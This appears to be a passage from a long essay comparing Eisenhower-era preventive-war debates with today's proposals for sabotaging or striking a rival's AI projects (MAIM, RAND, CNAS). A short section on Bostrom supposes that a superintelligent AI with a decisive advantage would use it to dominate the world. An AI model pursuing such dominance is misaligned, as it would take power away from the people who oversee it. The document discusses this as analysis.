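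NSC 162/2 allowed covert action as well. It directed officials to create problems for the Soviet Union, damage its relations with China, complicate its control of its satellite states and slow the growth of its military and economic strength. They were also to take "all feasible" covert measures to stop parties that answered to Moscow from gaining power elsewhere. The CIA had already helped overthrow Iran's government in August 1953, and it did the same in Guatemala in June 1954.

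### Using nuclear weapons first

NSC 162/2 included a rule, which the Council kept secret, that if fighting broke out, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The United States might therefore answer a conventional invasion with atomic bombs. This would have been first use of nuclear weapons, but not preventive war, because the other side would have started the fighting.

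Officials soon disagreed about what the rule meant. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, Smith (1953) explained that the State Department took it mainly as permission for the military to plan on having the weapons. The department believed the President still had to decide in each case whether to use them, after considering whether doing so would widen the war or drive away allies. Smith accepted that some cases would be "virtually automatic", above all retaliation for an atomic Pearl Harbor.

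Eisenhower's remarks in October fit Smith's reading fairly well. He told the Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not to plan on using them in "minor affairs". He said that using them in some places would make it look as if the United States were starting a global war.

Later papers allowed Eisenhower to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (1956), American forces would use these weapons as the President authorised, and he could authorise their use in advance. By 1959 designated commanders had to be prepared to use them "when required in defense of the command". A commander under attack might be unable to reach Washington, so some delegation made the threat of retaliation more believable. It also meant that an officer with incomplete information might have to decide whether an attack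 had begun.

The Council was still arguing in May 1957 about the use of nuclear weapons in local wars (National Security Council, 1957). In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, the Air Force expected to use them against China. Its leaders were astounded when Eisenhower required them to plan on using conventional bombs first, according to an Air Force history published by the National Security Archive (2008). This is good evidence that he kept control over whether to use nuclear weapons, at least in a crisis slow enough for him to give instructions.

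### LeMay and Sprague

In 1957 Robert Sprague helped direct the Gaither Committee, a group of outside experts studying how the United States could survive a nuclear attack. He described what happened next in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986).

When the committee visited SAC's headquarters in Omaha, LeMay brushed its members off, so a smaller group made a second visit, which Sprague thought was in mid-September. LeMay showed them a map of about 30 bases with the time each had needed to get its bombers into the air during a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that no American bomber would escape if the first warning came when Soviet bombers crossed the northern radar line, but LeMay did not seem worried.

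Sprague asked why, and LeMay took him to a nearby room where machines were printing messages from SAC aircraft, including some flying over the Soviet Union. LeMay said he would know from this intelligence if the Russians were massing their planes for an attack. If he concluded that they were, he would "knock the shit out of them before they get off the ground". Sprague objected that this was not national policy. LeMay agreed, according to Sprague, and said, "but it's my policy."

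Sprague was amazed but relieved, because he thought the country was in great danger without someone willing to act that way. He did not report the remark when he got back to Washington.

The only source for this exchange is Sprague's account in an interview 29 years later. The interviewer told him that Jerome Wiesner, who was on the same trip, remembered LeMay saying that his job was to make it possible for the President to change his mind. That would have been a much more ordinary thing to say, since a commander can prepare an option and leave the choice to the President. Sprague answered that he had been alone with LeMay and that Wiesner might be remembering another conversation.

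Some other details of Sprague's account do not fit. LeMay handed SAC over to General Thomas Power at the end of June 1957 and became the Air Force's vice chief of staff, so by September he no longer commanded the bombers he was supposedly ready to send. Either Sprague misremembered the date or LeMay was describing how he thought SAC should act. Sprague also said that a third of SAC's planes were in the air around the clock within a week of his report to Eisenhower that November. In fact, SAC was starting to keep bombers on alert on the ground, and did not have a third of them ready until 1960.

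But the substance of the remark is credible. The publisher's description of *Winning armageddon*, a history of LeMay's years at SAC, likewise presents him as advocating a first strike only when an enemy was clearly preparing to attack. Clodfelter's *Solidifying Foundation* quotes him telling his commanders in January 1956 that the Air Force had to win any war "no matter how it starts or how hollow the victory might be". If Sprague's account is right, LeMay was describing pre-emption, and the serious problem was that he seemed to claim the decision for himself.

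### Where prevention ended and pre-emption began

None of the wording that rejected preventive war mentioned a strike launched on warning of an attack. SAC's plans made such a strike attractive, because bombing an airfield does little good after the aircraft have left. In his January 1955 letter, Eisenhower wanted forces that could deter an attack and "blunt that attack if it comes". Retaliatory bombers could blunt it best by hitting Soviet bombers before most of them had taken off.

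The decision to pre-empt can be written in much the same way as the decision to start a preventive war. Let *w* be the chance that an enemy attack is really coming, A the harm if the enemy strikes first, and B the harm if the United States strikes first. Striking is the less costly choice if

**B < *w* × A.**

The decision to pre-empt follows the earlier inequality, with a shorter delay and, usually, a higher probability of attack. Suppose being struck first would cause losses of 100 units and striking first, 60. The United States should then pre-empt if it is more than 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming. A government that acted just above that threshold would start an unnecessary nuclear war nearly four times in ten.

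If the bombers are protected well enough to survive and fight back, being struck first might cause losses of 75 instead of 100, and the government should wait until it is more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. A secure force also makes an attack less likely, so any given warning is more likely to be false. The vulnerability that Sprague found therefore made pre-emption more tempting, and meant that the United States was not meeting the condition on which the planners had based NSC 162/2.

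The rejection of preventive war ruled out the Advance Study Group's proposal, which rested on a forecast of Soviet strength. A government that strikes pre-emptively, by contrast, can at least cite something it has observed, such as bombers gathering at forward bases.

In a crisis the difference would have been much harder to see. Because SAC was slow to get ready, a President who wanted to catch Soviet bombers on the ground might have had to give the order a day or more before they took off, when Soviet leaders could still have called off the attack. The bombers might also have massed for an exercise, or for defense after Soviet intelligence saw SAC getting ready. Each side could then have taken the other's precautions as proof that an attack was coming.

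Eisenhower's legal scruples would also have been hard to apply. He had insisted on going to Congress before any strike on China over Quemoy, but if Soviet bombers had seemed about to leave for American cities, he would have had no time for a vote. He would have had to treat their preparations as an attack that had already begun, which is close to the definition of aggression that General Anderson had used to defend preventive war.

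The written policy could keep officials from planning a war for a convenient date, but it was unlikely to settle how they should respond to an ambiguous warning. That depended on who interpreted the evidence, how quickly they had to act and whether the bombers could survive if they waited. The alert that SAC began in 1957 probably did more to make waiting possible than the sentence from NSC 5440 did.

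## Did later events bear out the refusal?

The general war that Radford expected never came. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States, and it broke up in December 1991, 37 years after the Council refused to force a showdown. Most of the predictions behind the refusal proved more accurate than the Chiefs' predictions. But the two countries came close to nuclear war, and most of Eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control until 1989, so the peaceful outcome is weaker evidence for the decision than it first appears.

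### The predictions of 1953 and 1954

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Radford: a showdown by 1959 or 1960 | Crises over Berlin (1958–61) and Cuba (October 1962), but no general war |
| Joint Chiefs: the United States might be isolated within a few years | NATO survived; France left its military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance |
| Dulles: China would become more independent of Moscow | Soviet advisers left China in 1960, the quarrel was public by 1963, and the two armies fought on their border in 1969 |
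| Dulles: nationalism might grow in Eastern Europe | Soviet troops put down Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968; the communist governments fell in 1989 |
| Wilson: communism would destroy itself | The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991; the Communist Party still governs China |
| Eisenhower: an endless arms contest would lead to war or dictatorship | Neither happened |

Radford was nearly right about when Moscow would force a confrontation. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and the Cuban missile crisis, the worst crisis of the Cold War, came four years later. But Radford expected the confrontation to come once the Soviets reached a nuclear balance, and Khrushchev acted while they were still far behind. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that they had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United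 States. When the two countries reached rough parity, around 1970, they were already negotiating limits on their arsenals, and they signed the first agreements in May 1972.

The Chiefs' warning about piecemeal expansion proved somewhat more accurate. Cuba joined the Soviet side after its revolution in 1959, a Soviet-backed movement took power in Angola in 1975, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. None of this isolated the United States, though, and the war in Afghanistan weakened the Soviet Union.

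Events fairly soon proved Dulles right about China. He had hoped that a divided bloc would be more cautious because Moscow would have to consider its partners, but China became a second enemy for Moscow instead. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards and killed 31 of them. That August a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Preble and Ruiz (2026) quote the officer's claim that such a strike would remove the Chinese threat "for decades" in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

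The Soviet leaders now faced the question that Eisenhower had faced in 1954, with China as the rising rival. They did not attack, though an American intelligence estimate of that month noted that they had reasons to think "the most propitious time for an attack is soon", almost the phrase Eisenhower had used in his memorandum to Dulles.

Wilson gave no date for the end of communism, so his prediction was hard to refute. Someone who checked it in 1975 could reasonably have called it wrong. It also came true too late to prevent the danger that worried the Chiefs. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, it had been able to destroy the United States for more than twenty years, and Russia inherited its weapons.

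Eisenhower's own forecast was the least accurate. American military spending fell from roughly a tenth of national output in the mid-1950s to about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s, and the country kept its elections and courts. He had relied on that forecast in September 1953 when he argued that duty might require starting a war.

### What presidents made of the advantage

In 1954 Radford promised a successful outcome if war came while the United States was still ahead. By 1962 President John F. Kennedy had a far larger arsenal than Eisenhower's, with more than 25,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,350 or so, but he took little comfort from it. On 16 October, after American aircraft had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, he told his advisers that the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Preble and Ruiz also quote him telling his Secretary of Defense afterwards that the missiles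 in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". He ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned in 1980 on the need for superiority, said in 1984 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

C. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's Treasury Secretary, disagreed. He thought American nuclear preponderance had made the Russians back off. Preble and Ruiz discount his view because he did not know about the deal over Turkey. That is a good reason to doubt his account of how the crisis ended, but Kennedy's remarks do not settle the matter either, because they show what Kennedy felt and Dillon's claim was about Khrushchev. The American lead may have frightened Khrushchev more than it reassured Kennedy. Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to narrow that lead, so the lead helped cause the crisis.

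Preble and Ruiz also cite a count by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts to coerce rivals that had none, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 per cent of theirs. The weapons did not necessarily reduce the chances of success, because nuclear states may make harder demands. Still, the figures are evidence against the Chiefs' belief that the United States could have used its lead to extract large concessions in 1955.

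### The part that luck played

On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. The captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused his consent. Preble and Ruiz think that without him the crew would probably have fired the torpedo. The story rests largely on crew members' recollections from decades later, which differ on details. But the submarine did carry a nuclear torpedo, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have controlled what its officers did with it.

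False alarms added to the danger. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Such dangers came with Eisenhower's decision to live with a Soviet arsenal that could destroy the United States. For decades, both countries depended on warning systems that sometimes failed.

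The refusal also left Eastern Europeans under Soviet control. When Hungarians rose up in 1956, Soviet troops killed about 2,500 of them and some 200,000 fled the country. The United States did not intervene. For Hungarians, Poles and Czechs, the gradual loosening that Dulles predicted took another 35 years. But a preventive war would hardly have rescued them, because the American war plan for 1955 targeted nearly every major city in the Soviet bloc, including theirs.

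### A good decision and a good result

A government can make a bad decision and get a good result, or the reverse. The cost formula uses *p*, the best estimate at the time of the chance of a later war. If *p* was 40 per cent, waiting would have led to peace six times out of ten, whether or not it was wise.

For the same reason, decades of peace are weaker evidence about *p* than we might expect. Suppose someone in 1955 thought it equally likely that *p* was 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Peace would follow nine times in ten if the lower figure was right, and five times in ten if the higher one was. After seeing the peace, they should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 per cent to 9/(9 + 5), or about 64 per cent, which leaves about a 36 per cent chance that the higher figure was right.

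The close calls are some reason to think that *p* was not small. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the President put the odds of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. Combining the lower figure with a 10 per cent chance of war from all the other crises and alarms gives a total of 40 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of war each year from 1955 to 1991 would give a total of about 31 per cent.

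In the earlier calculation, which used several invented numbers, a strike in 1955 had to reduce the chance of a later war by 43 percentage points to save lives overall. If the chance was 40 per cent to begin with, no strike could have done that. If only American and Western European deaths are counted, the necessary reduction was 19 points, so a strike that cut the chance from 40 to 20 per cent would have been worthwhile. On these numbers, the refusal looks right to anyone who gives weight to Soviet lives, but much less clearly right to anyone who doesn't.

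### Why leading powers hold back

Political scientists have tried to explain why some declining powers attack and others wait. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the strongest military power usually starts major wars, and does so when it expects a deep decline it cannot stop. Like Levy, he thinks the motive to attack is stronger when there are only two great powers. At first sight, his theory fits the United States in 1954 very well.

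Copeland explains cases of restraint by arguing that military strength is only one kind of power. A state that leads in arms but lags in industry, population or resources has the most to fear, because it cannot catch up again once it falls behind. Germany saw itself in this position relative to Russia in 1914. The United States had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union and could expect to keep pace with any Soviet build-up. This explanation fits the New Look, but it doesn't fully address the fear of atomic plenty, because keeping pace could not prevent that plenty.

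Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro propose a simpler rule in *Known Unknowns* (2014). A state has reason to start a preventive war only if the shift in power it would prevent is larger than the losses from the war. Their measure of the shift includes what a stronger rival could gain by threats, which the earlier formula leaves out. In 1954 the expected shift was large, but so were the expected losses, because Western Europe was exposed and dozens of Soviet bombs were likely to survive. In 2003 the Bush administration expected to defeat Iraq with small losses and feared a large shift if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons.

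Debs and Monteiro also treat uncertainty as central. If the stronger state could see everything its rival was building, the threat of attack would usually be enough to stop the rival from arming. War becomes more likely when the stronger state cannot see this, and it may then attack a rival that is not arming. The United States invaded Iraq to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

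Iraq is also the obvious counterexample to Schweller's claim that democracies do not start preventive wars. A defender could exclude Iraq by limiting the claim to wars against rising great powers. But if democracies refrain only when the enemy is strong, they seem to be responding to the likely losses more than to principle. The Soviet Union's restraint towards China in 1969 shows that a government can hold back without answering to voters.

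Public opinion did not force the change. In Carnegie Council's interview *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone said that since the early 1990s presidents had led public opinion on preventive wars instead of following it. Presidents still decided against some attacks. Bill Clinton rejected his Defense Secretary's advice to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994, and George W. Bush, who invaded Iraq, refused in 2007 to approve an Israeli attack on Iran.

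Eisenhower's refusal doesn't show which of these theories is right, because all of them can explain it. He led a democracy with a strong economy, and the war would have been extremely destructive.

### The preventive war paradox

*Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) adds a reason for restraint that applies even when the attacker is sure to win. A successful attack can leave the attacker less safe, because the defeated country wants revenge and arms faster, and other countries may join it out of fear. In the formula, the strike raises *r*, the chance of a later war after striking. If *r* rises above *p*, striking is a mistake even if the attacker loses nothing in carrying it out.

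Silverstone's main example is Bismarck. In 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany four years earlier, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, estimated that a French war of revenge in 1877 would kill 100,000 more German soldiers than a war fought soon. Rumours alone of a German attack led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia. Bismarck concluded that an attack would have turned all of Europe against Germany. He refused again in 1887, when Moltke wanted to strike Russia that winter.

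Moltke's supporters could have pointed to 1914, when Germany had to fight France and a stronger Russia at the same time. But Germany and Russia stayed at peace for 26 years after Bismarck's refusal, and the war also depended on the choices of later German leaders, who let the treaty with Russia lapse in 1890.

In the 2019 interview Silverstone said he had found only two preventive attacks in 2,500 years of history that did not bring worse hostility. The first was Rome's complete destruction of Carthage. The second was Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian nuclear site, after which Israel privately told the Syrian government that it would keep quiet if Syria did. Silverstone also thinks covert sabotage is less likely to backfire. A government that can pretend nothing happened is under less pressure to retaliate. He gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that wrecked thousands of the centrifuges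 Iran used to enrich uranium.

Silverstone's count probably exaggerates how often attacks backfire. Governments tend to attack rivals that are already hostile, and some of those rivals would have armed and sought revenge anyway. To show that an attack made things worse, we need evidence that the target's aims changed afterwards.

### Osirak and Iran

Israel's June 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor offers some evidence. Silverstone says that Iraq decided only after the attack that it needed a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran’s bomb* includes a 2005 article in which the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis calls the raid's success a popular myth. Iraq went on to build a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. But Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and we don't know whether it would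 have had one if the reactor had survived. The raid seems to have closed one route to a bomb while giving Iraq a stronger motive to pursue another that was harder to detect.

The attacks on Iran are a more recent test, and the conflict continues. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined several days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, neither American nor Israeli intelligence had suggested in the days before the attack that Iran had decided to build a weapon. That makes the attack preventive rather than pre-emptive.

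The first American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear program bought some time. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that before the strikes, American agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterward, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, but by May it had not changed the estimate, partly because American forces had concentrated on other targets. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security found more serious damage to the work of turning enriched uranium into a weapon. Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists, whose experience would be hard to replace.

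The effect on Iran's intentions is less clear. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned Bush that an attack would "guarantee that the Iranians will develop nuclear weapons". Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that Iran had stayed close to a bomb for years without building one, probably because its leaders feared that building one would bring an attack. After the attack came anyway, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. Other Iranians argued that a few bombs would not protect the country, or that its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil shipping route, was a better deterrent. In August 2026 Zimmt thought the debate was unresolved.

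American intelligence analysts were more definite. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that they believed the new Supreme Leader wanted a warhead for a long-range missile. Both accounts could be right, since he might have decided while others were still arguing. If the analysts are right, Gates was right about what Iran would want, though Iran is not known to have built a bomb. The attacks did not bring peace either. By September, American agencies thought Iran was determined to continue the war, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

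The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every site that Israel and the United States had bombed, and that the agency did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency also has not been able to verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. LeMay's planners had expected to miss Soviet targets because their information was poor. The planners of the attacks on Iran had much better intelligence and faced an enemy with no nuclear weapons, but the attacks still left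 behind material that nobody outside Iran can account for.

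## Who proposes acting against a rival's AI project today?

The proposals come mostly from researchers and think tanks. In March 2025, two technology executives and an AI safety researcher suggested that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In August 2026, an American think tank urged the United States to rehearse how it might stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. Other researchers, several of them at RAND, have answered that the danger is smaller than it looks or that threats would make it worse.

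### How a lead of months could last

A lead of a few months matters little in most technologies, but it may matter more in AI because AI systems can do AI research. A country whose systems help build their successors faster could pull away from its rivals.

In an invented example, country A is eight months ahead of country B, and each makes one unit of progress a month. A then builds a system that makes its research five times faster. B builds the same system eight months later, and by then A has made another 40 units of progress, so the gap has grown from 8 units to 40. But B now also makes five units of progress a month, so it is still eight months behind despite the larger gap in capability.

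So faster research alone does not make a lead permanent. A would have to use its temporary superiority to keep B from following, or B would have to lack something it needs, such as advanced chips. B might also catch up early by stealing A's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has a copy run it. If A's leaders accept this, their position is similar to the one the Joint Chiefs saw in 1954, with a large advantage that will shrink unless they use it.

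### The present gap

Recent estimates put Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published on 27 November, that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls on chips and an American crackdown on "distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, so this gap is also a rough estimate of the Chinese lag.

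American and Chinese sources disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. According to The Decoder, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model, performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had described its model as close to the current American ones. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record.

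These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a 3 per cent difference in test scores can take months to close, especially when the best models are near the top of the scale. None of them covers unreleased models, so a government worried about a rival's secret project would be guessing, as the CIA was about Soviet bombers.

### Bostrom and the atomic monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. He asked whether the first project to build such a machine could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. The American atomic monopoly was an obvious case to examine, since the United States did not use it to take over.

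Bostrom thought the United States could have tried to make its nuclear monopoly permanent in two ways. It could have attacked, or threatened to attack, any country that started to build a bomb. Or it could have used the monopoly to bargain for a strong international authority that alone would hold nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the same choice and names two supporters of force, the socialist Bertrand Russell and the right-wing mathematician John von Neumann. The United States tried a version of the peaceful course in 1946 with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

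Russell's position was closer to an ultimatum than to a surprise attack. He wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control. He later repeatedly denied having supported this, then conceded that in a way he had.

Bostrom asked whether a superintelligent AI with such an advantage would hold back as the United States had, and he doubted it. Human governments are averse to risk, unsure of their chances and hard to coordinate, and an AI might have none of these limits. Bostrom was not advising states to strike first. According to an archived encyclopaedia article, *Nick Bostrom*, he also used Russell and von Neumann as evidence that very intelligent minds are not necessarily gentle.

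The United States had too few bombs during its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a state would do with a decisive advantage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, as described in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

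The measures start with espionage to find out what a rival is building, then escalate to covert cyberattacks to disrupt the work and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this situation, whether or not they admit it. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities. MAIM is only one part of their strategy, which also includes keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

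The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. That threat applied only after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act because a rival was close to building something. The closest precedent is General Groves's suggestion in 1946 that a ruthless United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. MAIM also resembles Task Force B's plan to draw a line around the Soviet bloc, except that it is much easier to see an army crossing a frontier than a research project reaching a threshold.

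*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race because a successful threat would slow both sides without being carried out. The paper also notes that deterrence would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it, and that it could lead to military escalation. Better security at a data centre would protect its model weights from theft, but it could also make a bombing more likely. If a project became very hard to sabotage by computer or by other covert means, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

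*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a threat of preventive war and proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead. "War" is too strong a word for a covert cyberattack that slows a training run, and Silverstone thinks secret sabotage is less likely than bombing to backfire. But the word does fit the most extreme measures, such as a missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre, which would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

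### A leader's strike and a follower's strike

MAIM applies to any state, but a leading state would attack for different reasons than a trailing one.

| | Leader's strike | Follower's strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The state that is ahead | The state that is behind |
| What it fears | The rival will catch up | The rival will use its lead to dominate |
| Cold War counterpart | The United States from 1949 to 1955 | The Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949 |
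| What that state did | Built up its forces and learned to live with a Soviet arsenal | Spied on the American project and built its own bomb |
| Possible AI case | A state with AGI attacks a rival's project to stay the only one | A state without AGI attacks a project that seems about to succeed |

Eisenhower had to decide whether to strike while his country was ahead. He worried about what the Soviet Union could do once it caught up. During the American nuclear monopoly, Stalin had to worry about what the United States could already do, and he had no bomb to retaliate with. His army could have invaded Western Europe, but that would not have stopped the United States from making more bombs.

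The calculation for a follower's strike has the same form as the earlier one, with domination in place of a later war. Let D be the harm of being dominated, *a* the chance of it if the rival's project continues, and *b* the chance of it after a strike. Striking is the cheaper course if

**C-now < (*a* − *b*) × D.**

For domination to happen, the rival has to succeed, gain enough power from its success, and use that power. Suppose D is 100 units, and a strike would cause losses of 40 and remove the danger completely. If the follower thinks each of the three steps is 50 per cent likely, *a* is about 12 per cent and the strike is not worthwhile. If it thinks each is 90 per cent likely, *a* is about 73 per cent and the strike looks worthwhile. Fairly modest changes in belief about each step can therefore change whether the follower decides to strike.

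In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low. They thought a preventive attack was more likely to come from a leader trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from a rival trying to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding.

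This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might expect its help in winning, whereas a follower would be attacking a strong opponent over something that might never work. But the conclusion comes from reasoning about scenarios, since there are no real cases to study. Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree with it, because they expect a bid for dominance to provoke sabotage almost always.

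The think tank CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former member of Barack Obama's national security staff, recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Stokes was thinking of a surprise Chinese breakthrough. The United States leads now, but after such a breakthrough it would be attacking as a country about to fall behind, though with the armed forces of a leading power. The proposal therefore does not fit neatly into either category.

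Stokes asked the government to consider military strikes on Chinese AI data centres, including before China had AGI, and to weigh the risk that they would lead to general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, makes the proposal sound more definite than it was. Stokes still went much further than most American analysts have in public. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future.

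Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was at war at the time and was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

### Whether leaders believe in a decisive lead

Most of the disagreement is about the second step in the follower's calculation, whether AGI would give its owner enough power to dominate. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that armies adapt quickly when they are losing, and that even a perfect intelligence would face most of the obstacles that make it hard for one great power to defeat another. Policymakers who accept these arguments have less reason to hurry or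 to strike.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. In 1954, those procedures gave Dulles two National Security Council meetings in which to rebut the Joint Chiefs' argument.

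Chinese leaders may see less at stake. Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives in written testimony that they aim to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government services, rather than to build AGI. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but may never matter as much there as it does in Silicon Valley. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American projects closely, partly because American security is too weak to keep Chinese spies out. It also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. China might therefore watch an American project succeed and see no reason to sabotage it until it was too late.

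That would make a Chinese attack less likely and MAIM less useful as a deterrent. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, that if the RAND study is right, telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could raise the chance of war, while keeping it from them would leave them unprepared. Keeping it from them hardly seems possible now that heads of government discuss the subject in public.

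In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid depending on anyone's forecast. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for new weapons that a rival might develop with AI, so that it could survive the arrival of AGI no matter who got there first. They do not offer this as a way to win or slow the race. The idea is similar to protecting SAC's bombers so that the United States could safely wait.

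### What the two governments have said

American and Chinese officials have talked more about winning and containment than about attacks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and called for continued limits on chip sales to China, but he also thought a worldwide AI slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

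Neither side threatened force in these statements. But Trump's remark, taken literally, expresses the belief that makes a strike by the trailing country look reasonable, and the commerce ministry's complaint is one a trailing country would make. Chip controls may slow China down but also convince its leaders that the United States means to keep them behind permanently.

Later that month Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in the United States. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If a large data centre failed without explanation, either government could use the channel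 to ask the other about it before deciding that it had been sabotaged.

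## Which of Eisenhower's reasons apply to a lead in AI?

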